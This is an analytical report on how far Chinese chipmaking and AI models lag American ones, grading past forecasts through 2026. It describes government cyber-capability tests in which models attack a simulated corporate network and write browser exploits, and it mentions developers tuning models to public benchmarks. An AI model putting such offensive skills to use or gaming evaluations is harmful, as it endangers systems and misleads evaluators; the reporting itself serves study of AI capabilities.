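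China remains far behind in lithography. In July 2026, Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* identified a little-known state company, Aishengna, as the maker of China's first immersion DUV machines. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while James puts ASML's output at 130 a year. ASML's shares fell 8% on the first report, but JP Morgan analysts cautioned that making a few machines is very different from making ones that run reliably over thousands of wafers. UBS expects high-volume production in two to five years. Low and colleagues, writing a month before the news, expected large-scale use at 7 nanometres in the mid-2030s. Both forecasts can be right, since the new machines are still being tested at 28 nanometres.

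Of the forecasts still open, the longest-range is that China will make 66% of its advanced chips by 2035 (Li, 2026, *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand*). *China to fall short of Made in China 2025 localisation target* (Ye) reports that IC Insights said in 2020 that China could not become fully self-sufficient in chips within five to ten years. That forecast runs until 2030.

### Why the doubters did better here

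These forecasts held up partly because predicting that China would miss the 70% target was much easier than predicting that it would never lead. But Gupta and Wang's broader claim that China could not be a global innovation leader also held in chips for the full ten years it covered, although it had failed in solar panels and battery pack design.

In solar power, German companies sold Chinese factories their newest machines and taught the factories how to use them. Chipmaking, by contrast, has a chokepoint, an input that the rest of the industry needs in order to advance but that very few companies supply. That input is the EUV machine, which has more than 100,000 components. ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, and it partly owns some of them or has contracts that bar them from selling the same parts to anyone else. The tacit knowledge needed to build the machines is mostly inside ASML and its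 suppliers. China has obtained some of it by hiring ASML's engineers, and Reuters' sources thought China's EUV prototype would have been nearly impossible without them.

Lithography machines also improve through use. TSMC's engineers worked so closely with ASML's that a TSMC director called them "one team". Chinese chipmakers had little reason to work that closely with a Chinese supplier while they could buy a better machine from ASML. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had dared to run the Chinese machines in its factories. Export controls are delaying China's advanced chips, but they are also giving Chinese toolmakers their first serious customers.

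The frontier also moves faster in chips than in solar panels. The average solar panel's efficiency rose from 14% to 18% in 12 years, and a slightly older design still sold at a slightly lower price. TSMC went from 7-nanometre to 2-nanometre chips in about seven years. A chip that is five years out of date can still run a washing machine, but it can't compete for use in expensive phones or new data centres, where much of the profit is.

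Schooling and politics explain much less. Chinese makers of flash memory, etching machines and lithography machines hire from the same universities and work under the same Communist Party, yet their lags range from under a year to more than two decades. On chips, the sceptics were right mostly where the Gillis' argument about tacit knowledge applies.

The table treats GAO's estimates as lag forecasts. The collapse forecast stands for a view that several commentators shared.

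| Forecast | Date | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| China two years or less behind (GAO) | 2002 | SMIC made 0.13-micron chips by about 2004 | Held by feature size |
| China one to two years behind (GAO) | 2008 | SMIC took about four years to reach 45 nm | Failed |
| China cannot be a global innovation leader (Gupta and Wang) | 2013 | No clear lead in any major type of chip by 2023 | Held for chips |
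| China makes 70% of its chips by 2025 (Chinese government) | 2015 | About 18% | Failed (official target) |
| China makes 19.4% of its chips in 2025 (IC Insights) | 2021 | About 18% | Held |
| China self-sufficient at 28 nm by the end of 2021 (Gabriel and Venturelli) | 2021 | Home-built machines still in testing in 2026 | Failed |
| SMIC's N+2 process needs EUV (Gabriel and Venturelli) | 2021 | In a Huawei phone by 2023, without EUV | Failed |
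| Export controls destroy China's chip industry | 2022 | Factories full in 2026 | Failed |
| China stays at least a generation behind (US government) | 2022 | Three generations behind in 2026 | Untestable until 2032, holding so far (official target) |
| China 10 to 15 years behind in lithography (Fouquet) | 2024 | EUV prototype only | Untestable so far |
| Working chips from the EUV prototype by 2028 (Chinese government) | 2025 | None reported yet | Untestable until 2028 (official target) |

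## How far behind the best American AI models are Chinese ones?

China's AI chips trail Nvidia's by three years or more, but its AI models trail the best American ones by only months. In spring 2026, estimates of the gap for one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, ranged from two to eight months, depending on who measured it. Other measures give the gap as a percentage.

Nearly all these estimates start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as solving maths problems or fixing faulty programs. Each benchmark covers only a few skills and is no longer useful for comparing models once they all score near 100%, so testers combine several.

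### Counting in months

Epoch AI, an American research group, combines results from dozens of benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary, with one 2024 model fixed at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, fixed at 150. To measure China's lag on a given day, the group takes the best Chinese score up to that day and works out how much earlier an American model first beat it by more than a point.

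Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models lagged the best American ones by an average of seven months, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. The longest lag followed OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023, which no Chinese model passed until May 2024. Every model that held the record in those years was American.

By the scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026, the lag from January to August averaged about seven months when measured from the last American record-holder that China had matched, and about six when measured from the first one it had not. The lag has hardly changed, even though American progress has sped up. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason through a problem before answering, compared with about 6 points a year before then.

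The steady lag doesn't show how Chinese companies keep up, because it would look the same whether they only borrowed or did original work at the American pace.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the US Commerce Department, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out in April 2026, was about eight months behind the frontier and roughly level with GPT-5 (CAISI, 2026). The centre assigns each model an ability *a* and each task a difficulty *d*, choosing the values that best fit all the results. The model's chance of success on a task is 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(*d* − *a*)), which is one half when *a* equals *d*.

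CAISI then rescales the abilities so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, scored 1,260. That 460-point lead multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time.

### Why per cent and months disagree

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the American lead at 2.7% in March. That figure comes from Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. The top ratings were around 1,500, so a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, and people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. The percentage depends on where Arena's scale starts, and the same lead would be 8% if the scale started 1,000 points lower.

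Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, also reports the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the gap averaged 10 to 15% over the previous year, then fell to 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3%, another record low.

A smaller gap in scores doesn't always mean a shorter lag. In May 2024 the best Chinese model on Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek-V2, scored 124.6 and the best American one 127.6. The gap was 2.4%, but the lag was 14 months, because American models had barely improved since GPT-4. In July 2026 Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, scored 157.3, against 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The gap was larger, at 3.2%, but the lag was only four to five months, because American models were improving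 much faster.

Months are the better unit for grading forecasts, because lag forecasts are usually given in months or years and a lag in months doesn't depend on where a scale begins. Someone choosing a model today would care more about the share of tasks each one completes.

Even a figure in months depends on the method. Epoch AI also compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. This is close to a comparison of countries, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. From January to late May 2026, the best open model was on average 8 points behind the best closed one. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes about seven months to rise that far (8 ÷ 14 × 12), but the published lag was four months.

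Most of the difference comes from the test for catching up. Benchmark scores are uncertain, so the researchers recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the results. They counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. An open model that is probably a little worse can pass that test. When they required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. The remaining month is small enough that it could come from rounding and the frontier moving in jumps.

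The 5% rule also makes the estimated lag shorter when scores are noisier, because noise makes it harder to show that one model is better than another. Six months is the fairer estimate of how long open models took to reach a given level, since the four-month figure measures how long they took to get close enough that the data could not show they were still below it.

### Kimi K3's summer

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that it entered the ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, in third place, behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On Epoch AI's index, it ranked eighth, behind seven American models. All seven came from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the index includes several models from each, so the two rankings are closer than they seem.

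Kimi K3 cut China's lag on Epoch AI's scores overnight from seven or eight months to four or five. The lag grows by a day every day until a Chinese company sets a new national record, and by the start of September it was back to six or seven months. By the middle of that month, Kimi K3 was ninth on the Artificial Analysis ranking, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. Accurate accounts of China's position could therefore have been quite different in July and September.

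Kimi K3 looked much weaker in tests of hacking ability. For their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart had it attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven of ten for the two most reliable American models.

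The testers also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser and asked it to write programs that exploit them. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choice, while the strongest American models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

Even so, Kimi K3 was probably no more than about five months behind. CAISI had already found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February, and Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on both tests. American models had improved so quickly at hacking that a few months made a large difference. The evidence is thin, though, because the two institutes could run only some of their usual tests on Kimi K3.

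A broad score can also hide skills in which China is level or ahead. An index of maths, science and programming, for example, would miss a lead in video. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, points to Seedance, one of the most capable video generators, made by TikTok's owner ByteDance. Gul suggests that no single Chinese company may ever beat the top American ones at everything, but that different companies may take the lead in different skills.

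### What moves the estimates

The choice of tests matters most. DeepSeek's own results put V4 about level with American models that were two months old, while CAISI's results put it level with one that was eight months old. These are some of CAISI's scores:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|
| School maths competition (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| School maths competition (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100% | 97% |
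| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 96% | 90% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, not public) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, not public) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive) | 71% | 32% |

The two models look almost equal on the first three tests because both score close to full marks, so those tests can't show how much better one of them is. CAISI found the same pattern the previous autumn, when it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Kimi beat GPT-5 on one maths test, 93% to 92%, but solved only 40% of the tasks in a hacking test on which GPT-5 solved 74%.

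Some of the large gaps are on private tests, whose tasks developers can't see in advance. A developer can train a model on tasks that resemble a public benchmark, and the benchmark's answers may end up in the training data by accident. Either way, the model's score rises more than its skill does. Epoch AI thinks this may be why open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, and that its estimate of the open-weight models' lag is probably too short as a result.

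GLM-5.2 may have been tuned to public tests. Bloomberg Intelligence noted that it reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model writes and runs programs over many steps. But it scored 42% on PortBench, slightly below DeepSeek V4 and far below GPT-5.5. Tuning can't explain everything, though, because DeepSeek V4 did worst of all on the hacking challenges, which are public. Chinese models seem to have a real weakness in long tasks that need many correct steps.

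Another influence is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published by the Washington think tank SCSP, repeats Anthropic's allegation that four Chinese companies made at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. The counts are Anthropic's own, and it competes with the companies it accuses.

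Distillation can improve a model's real ability as well as its scores, so a tester can't simply subtract its effect. The size of that effect is also unclear. Anthropic attributed 13 million exchanges to MiniMax and 3.4 million to Moonshot, yet MiniMax's best model on Epoch AI's index scored nearly 10 points below Moonshot's Kimi K3. The counts cover different periods and some exchanges are more useful than others, but the comparison suggests that copying answers in bulk is not enough. SCSP accepts that Chinese engineers have made genuine gains and that benchmark data can't separate them from the effects of distillation.

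tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, think the more important question is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other channels. If the second part is large, Chinese progress would slow soon after American progress did, and a seven-month lag would not mean that China could reach today's frontier alone in seven months. This is a good reason not to treat the lag as a measure of independence. It still answers the narrower question of when Chinese users get a given level of ability.

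American companies also have unreleased models, which the indexes usually leave out. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes one partly released model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations. It scored 57% on the browser-flaw test, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5, 38% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 21% for GLM-5.2. Including it nearly doubles the American lead on that test, to 36 percentage points. Chinese companies may hold models back too, but they have less reason to, since most of them compete by giving their models away.

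### Is the US government's test fair?

CAISI has a stake in the result. The Trump administration's AI plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and it is part of the Commerce Department, which is responsible for promoting American industry. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind."

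CAISI's method is also open to objections. Outsiders can't check a private test, and CAISI hadn't published a full description of PortBench when it tested DeepSeek V4 on it. CAISI's scoring model gives each AI system a single ability, although DeepSeek V4 equals GPT-5.5 in one maths competition and solves less than half as many hacking challenges. The overall score therefore depends on how the subjects are weighted. CAISI weights them equally, and giving hacking less weight would probably shorten the estimated lag. CAISI also switched off some of the American models' safeguards for the capability tests, so those models may have performed better than the versions available to the public.

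CAISI says it committed to the full set of benchmarks in advance, rather than picking them by their results. It used the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on the science questions to check that it was running the model properly. For GLM-5.2, it used Z.ai's own instructions for the maths tests, without which the scores were 5 to 10% lower. It also reported a finding in DeepSeek's favour, that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

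Epoch AI's scores are a better check because they come from a private group that uses a different method. Each range in the table's last column runs from the first American record-holder that the Chinese model failed to match to the last one it matched.

| Model | Released | Lag by developer's figures | Lag by CAISI's tests | Lag on Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 2 months | 8 months | 7 to 9 months |
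| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | under 2 months (coding only) | 6 months | 7 to 8 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | – | – | 4 to 5 months |

CAISI rated DeepSeek V4 about as low as the index did, and GLM-5.2 slightly higher than the index did. Any bias CAISI has against Chinese models is too small to show up here. The two methods share some benchmarks, so they are not fully independent, but their agreement makes the developers' figures hard to accept as measures of general ability.

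The fall in the gap from eight months to six between CAISI's two reports is weaker evidence that China was catching up, because some of it may come from a change in the tests. The second report left out abstract reasoning, on which DeepSeek V4 had done badly, and added the browser-flaw test.

### The position at the end of 2026

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but had fallen behind schedule. An anonymous source blamed the delay partly on American companies' increasingly effective measures against distillation. On 23 November Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models three or four times the size. That claim is about efficiency and doesn't show how close the model is to the best American ones.

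A US rule that took effect on 19 November also restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in foreign data centres. On 27 November, Tom's Hardware warned in the headline of Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that the gap could reach nine months. That warning is about how far Chinese models may fall behind, so it is compatible with China Daily's 3% figure from October, which describes scores already achieved.

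Epoch AI's trend allows a rough estimate for early December. If the American frontier has kept rising at 14 points a year, it is now at about 169. The trend line reached Kimi K3's score of 157 in February, so if no Chinese company had improved on that score, the lag would be almost ten months. To keep the lag at seven months, the best Chinese model would need to score 160 or 161. China's best score rose from 151 in April to 157 in July, so gaining another three or four points by December would not be very difficult, even with the recent delays.

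A lag of six to seven months is therefore a reasonable benchmark for grading forecasts about 2026, though it is somewhat less certain for the last quarter. The scores don't support the claim that China has taken the overall lead, since every model that held the record on the index up to September was American.

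## Did forecasts about who could build leading AI models come true?

Few well-known forecasters expected Chinese models to be six or seven months behind the best American ones in 2026. The most prominent forecasts from 2017 to 2021 were that China would catch up or win, while those from 2023 and early 2024 put it years behind.

### Beijing's plan and its retellings

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, set goals for AI. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), it wanted Chinese AI to be "in step with globally advanced levels" by 2020, "some technologies and applications" to lead the world by 2025, and China to be the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The planners thought China already led in recognising speech and images, but admitted that it lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

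China missed its 2020 goal for language models, because OpenAI released GPT-3 that June and no Chinese company matched it that year. The 2025 goal was much easier to meet, since "some technologies" could mean almost anything. By 2025, the best models that anyone could download were Chinese.

People soon began to repeat the plan in a bolder form. In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, summarised it at a Washington think tank, saying that China would catch up by 2020 and that by 2025 "they will be better than us". He attributed this to the Chinese government, according to the transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017). But the government had said it only of some technologies. The headline of Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) then presented his summary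 as his own prediction. A month later, CNAS's *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017) also stated that China had announced it would lead the world by 2025, and reported that some people in the military and Silicon Valley had scoffed.

Schmidt gave his own forecast later in the same session, when someone in the audience asked about the next five years. He assumed that the American lead would continue but that China would catch up extremely quickly, so that the two would "possibly" be at the same level. He found it hard to see how China could have passed the United States by then. That part of his forecast held, since China had not passed the United States when the five years ended in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. His forecast that the two would "possibly" be level is too hedged to grade.

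### Discovery or implementation?

The best argument that China would win in AI came from Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who had earlier doubted the originality of Chinese education. In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, Lee argued that AI had moved from an age of discovery to an age of implementation. In *The Four Waves of A.I.*, an essay adapted from the book, Lee (2018) counted only one true breakthrough in 60 years, deep learning, in which a program learns patterns from large amounts of data. If the next breakthrough was far off, the country that applied deep learning best would win.

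Kai-Fu Lee thought China would build the leading AI models. In IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, he said the algorithms were already well known, so success depended on speed, execution, capital and data. Chinese internet users spent half their time online in WeChat, which recorded what they bought, whom they talked to and where they went.

Two sources gave different dates for his forecast. Chandler (2018), in *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*, wrote that China would overtake the United States within a decade. NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the 'AI superpowers' war against the US* reported that China "could" overtake it in business uses of AI in as few as two years. The NYU Tandon version doesn't count as a forecast under the rules used here because it says "could", and Chandler's decade runs to 2028.

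But Lee's premise has already failed, because discovery still mattered a great deal. In 2017, a year before his book came out, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. OpenAI and others then found that much larger transformers could do things nobody had specifically trained them to do. The data advantage Lee described also turned out to be smaller than he thought, because language models learn mostly from public text, much of it in English, and shopping records are little help. He was right that widely known algorithms would let hard-working imitators catch up, which is a large part of why China is now only months behind.

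In 2020 Schmidt and the political scientist Graham Allison wrote in *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* that China was "on a trajectory to overtake the United States in the decade ahead". They pointed out that 900 million people used WeChat's payment service while 22 million Americans used Apple's, that Chinese teams had taken the top five places in a 2018 face-recognition contest, and that China had 219 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers while the United States had 116. Most of this evidence concerned resources or products that used older kinds of AI, and none of it measured the ability to build a general-purpose language model.

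Allison and Schmidt better understood what their forecast depended on. They wrote that China would have the advantage if the 2020s were a decade of implementation, but that America would have it if progress came from breakthroughs, because half the world's best AI researchers worked for American companies and the country could recruit from everywhere. So far, the decade has been closer to one of breakthroughs. They also rejected the view, which they attributed to many American national security experts, that China could never be more than a "near-peer competitor" in AI, but "near-peer" describes Chinese models in 2026 well.

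In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise it, gave a similar warning. Its *Final Report Executive Summary* said China had "the might, talent, and ambition" to become the world's AI leader within a decade "if current trends do not change". Schmidt and Work, in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, called China an AI peer in many areas and a leader in some applications. Trends did change, because the United States restricted chip exports and its companies invested far more than expected. The commission's forecast therefore can't be tested, and neither can the 2020 forecast, which also assumed that the United States would not change course.

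Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the US Air Force's chief software officer, said without any such condition that China's victory in AI was "already a done deal". Allison and colleagues quoted him in December 2021. Under the ten-year rule, the deadline for his forecast is 2031, but no Chinese model had led Epoch AI's index by September 2026.

These warnings were less independent than they looked, and the three or four expert forecasts of a Chinese victory amounted to something closer to one. Schmidt co-wrote the 2020 essay, chaired the commission and reviewed the 2021 Harvard report. The essay and the Harvard report both used Lee's contrast between implementation and breakthroughs, in nearly identical sentences.

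Jeffrey Ding, who studied Chinese AI at Oxford, was one of the dissenters. He thought China's abilities were exaggerated, according to *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019). His later work separates inventing a technology from spreading it through an economy, which he calls diffusion. He told the US Senate that, judged by diffusion, China was far from being a science and technology superpower (Ding, 2023, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*). An article in China Leadership Monitor similarly criticized Allison and Schmidt for concentrating on research rather than diffusion.

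Lee expected China to win because he thought it was good at putting known technology to use, while Ding thought it was bad at this. Ding's caution looks right for 2019, but the dispute over diffusion didn't help either side predict who could build the best models.

### After ChatGPT

ChatGPT made China look much weaker in AI. In March 2023 its science minister, Wang Zhigang, acknowledged that the country "must wait" for comparable results, according to The Nation's *China's Race to Become an AI Superpower*. That June, Toner, Xiao and Ding wrote in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2023) that China trailed in large language models by "years, not months". Chinese researchers had told them the gap was at least two or three years.

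They were answering people such as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had warned Congress that regulation could slow American companies and let China get ahead. They replied that China was too far behind for this to be a reason not to regulate.

The lag was much shorter than they thought. GPT-4 was the best American model when the article came out in June 2023, and DeepSeek-V2 passed it on Epoch AI's index in May 2024. That was 14 months after GPT-4's release and 11 months after the article, at least a year sooner than they had forecast. Two years had been about right for the previous generation. GLM-130B, the first downloadable Chinese model whose developers reported results as good as GPT-3's, appeared in August 2022, roughly two years after GPT-3. The researchers they spoke to may have based their estimate on that generation.

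Toner and her co-authors gave several reasons for expecting China to struggle:

- **Censorship.** Developers had no precise way to stop a model discussing forbidden subjects, and a mistake could be very costly in China, so they would have to make their models less useful. One Chinese chief executive joked that models there couldn't even count to ten, because eight and nine together suggest 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre.
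- **Regulation.** Draft rules from April 2023 would have made developers verify that their training data was true.
- **Chips.** Of the Chinese models they examined, 17 used Nvidia's chips and only three used Chinese ones.
- **Dependence on foreign research.** Chinese developers mostly reproduced and adjusted work published abroad, like a slower cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream.

Censorship has restricted what Chinese models say, but it hasn't limited their abilities as some forecasters expected. DeepSeek's models refuse to discuss Tiananmen, but this has no obvious effect on their mathematics or programming. The government also softened its rules before finalizing them in July 2023. The final version asked developers to improve the accuracy of their data rather than guarantee it, and exempted models that the public couldn't use.

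The point about chips held up better. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The slipstream argument is a conditional forecast that Chinese progress would slow if progress elsewhere did. American companies have not slowed down, so nobody has been able to test it.

The article also helped correct hype about WuDao 2.0, a Beijing model. In 2021 *Forbes* had been impressed that it had ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as GPT-3. Toner and her co-authors explained that WuDao combined the predictions of several smaller models, which inflated the count. They were right that the number meant little, although DeepSeek later used a refined version of this combined design to help cut its costs.

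Many also expected American chip controls to soon leave Chinese AI companies unable to compete, but this had proved wrong by early 2025. Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS wrote in October 2022 that the United States was strangling large parts of China's technology industry "with an intent to kill". He was describing the policy's aim, so his remark is not graded as a forecast. The controls may still have lengthened the lag, and it is impossible to know how close Chinese companies would have come with as many chips as they wanted.

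### Eric Schmidt's changing estimates

In October 2023, Harvard Gazette (2023) quoted Schmidt as saying that China was "a couple years behind" but that "they're going to win". He thought China was short of Chinese-language training data and advanced chips. The following May, he told Fortune (2024) that the United States was ahead by "two or three years probably", which he called "an eternity" in his world.

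Six months later, Schmidt had reversed himself. Mao and Patel (2024) reported in Harvard's student newspaper that he now thought the United States was falling behind China. In December he said that China had caught up over the previous six months "in a way that is remarkable", according to Fox Business' *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt calls for 'unplugging' AI systems*. Quartz reported from the same interview that China had caught up despite the chip restrictions.

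Schmidt's May 2024 estimate was too long by well over a year, because DeepSeek had passed that month's American models by January 2025, eight months later. His November estimate was also wrong, but by only a couple of months. American models still held the record when he spoke, and about two months later DeepSeek's R1 matched the reasoning model OpenAI was then selling.

Later coverage has also described a larger starting gap. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (July 2026) said China had gone from "up to five years behind" to a few months behind, but neither Schmidt nor the *Foreign Affairs* article had estimated a gap as long as five years.

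### What DeepSeek did

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou that grew out of a hedge fund, released its V3 model in late December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, on 20 January 2025. A week later, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day because investors feared AI companies would need far fewer chips than expected.

Much of the alarm was about a figure of $5.6 million, DeepSeek's estimate of the cost of V3's final training run. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 an hour for the 2.788 million chip-hours it used. The estimate leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and the cost of buying chips. The run used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, which would cost about $61 million at roughly $30,000 each. The World Economic Forum's *Why China's AI breakthroughs should come as no surprise* attributes the $5.6 million figure to R1 instead of V3.

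V3 still took unusually little computing to train. Training a language model takes about 6 calculations per parameter used for each token (a word or part of a word) that the model reads. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and it read 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released five months earlier, uses all 405 billion of its parameters for each token and read 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations. Meta therefore used more than 11 times as much computing as DeepSeek to train a model that did worse on most tests.

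The main saving came from a design called a mixture of experts. In most of V3's layers, a router sends each token to only eight of 256 small networks, called experts, plus one that every token uses. Google had built large models this way years before, but DeepSeek used many more and smaller experts than was usual, and found a new way to spread tokens evenly among them without making the model worse.

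DeepSeek's most original idea was probably multi-head latent attention, which it had introduced with V2. A model writing a long answer has to store information about every earlier token, which takes up a lot of the chip's memory. DeepSeek trained its model to store a compressed version. In V2, this and related changes cut the memory needed for this information by 93% compared with its previous model. DeepSeek also did much of V3's training with fast but imprecise 8-bit numbers, which few companies had shown to work on such a large model.

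R1 was a response to o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI had previewed in September 2024. OpenAI kept its training method secret, so DeepSeek worked out one of its own and published it:

1. The model writes a group of answers to a maths or programming problem.
2. A simple program checks each one and gives it a reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how much the rewards vary).
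4. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely.

If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then scores (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. When nearly all the answers are right, each right one gets a small score, so the model learns most from problems it only sometimes solves. DeepSeek also avoided the expense of training a second large model to judge the answers, as other methods do.

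DeepSeek used only this training for an experimental version called R1-Zero, without first showing the model worked examples of reasoning. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The finished R1 scored 79.8% and o1 scored 79.2%, according to State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*. That difference is about a fifth of one question on the 30-question competition.

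DeepSeek was therefore a fast follower that also did original work. OpenAI had shown that reasoning models were possible, and DeepSeek found a cheap way to build one. DeepSeek did more than the copying that Wadhwa and others had expected of Chinese companies, but it did not create a new industry, which is what would refute Wadhwa's forecast.

### Was DeepSeek a surprise?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that V3 roughly fit an existing trend, in which he estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability fell by about a factor of four each year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet seven to ten months before DeepSeek trained V3, and he said it cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If Sonnet cost $30 million, then on that trend a similar model would have cost between $9.4 million and $13.4 million by the time DeepSeek trained V3. V3's final training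 run cost $5.6 million, and Amodei thought the model was somewhat less capable than Sonnet.

Amodei competes with DeepSeek and wanted stricter chip controls, so he had reasons to play down its achievement, but his argument holds up fairly well. R1 came out about four months after the preview of o1, at the short end of the range of lags that Epoch AI has measured since 2023. V3 cost less than the trend suggested, though by a much smaller margin than the headlines implied. Unlike in the past, a Chinese company was the first to reach that cost level among those publishing their methods.

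The World Economic Forum article, published a few months after R1, gave a different reason for not being surprised. It credited China's engineering graduates, the 2017 plan, and close cooperation between the state, universities and companies. These probably helped, but all of them were visible in 2020, when some expected China to win, and in 2023, when well-informed people expected it to lag by years. A forecaster couldn't have used them to tell which outcome to expect.

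Better evidence was available in May 2024, when Schmidt put the American lead at two or three years. DeepSeek-V2 had just passed GPT-4, used the same memory-saving design as V3, and was so cheap to run that it started a price war in China.

DeepSeek's success was weak evidence that chip controls can't work. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the first version of the rules, and Chinese companies could buy it legally until the United States tightened them in October 2023. DeepSeek's parent company had also stockpiled thousands of better chips before the controls began. V3 showed what good engineers could do with slightly weakened chips, but it gave little evidence of how they would manage once those chips ran out.

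### Forecasts from 2024 to 2026

*State of AI*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, makes predictions for the following 12 months and grades them in the next edition. The October 2024 edition predicted that an open alternative to o1 would surpass it across a range of reasoning tests. R1 narrowly beat o1 on some tests but fell short on others, such as graduate-level science questions. An updated R1 from May 2025 clearly beat o1 on maths and science, so the prediction held.

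In October 2025, State of AI predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake US labs on a major leaderboard, such as LMArena (now called Arena) or the Artificial Analysis index. By mid-2026, Chinese models had reached the top five on LMArena, but none had taken and held first place. Kimi K3 entered the Artificial Analysis index in third place that July. With the 30% margin, the prediction has until late January 2027 to come true. It will probably fail, although the forecasters were right that the gap was small enough for a well-timed release to close.

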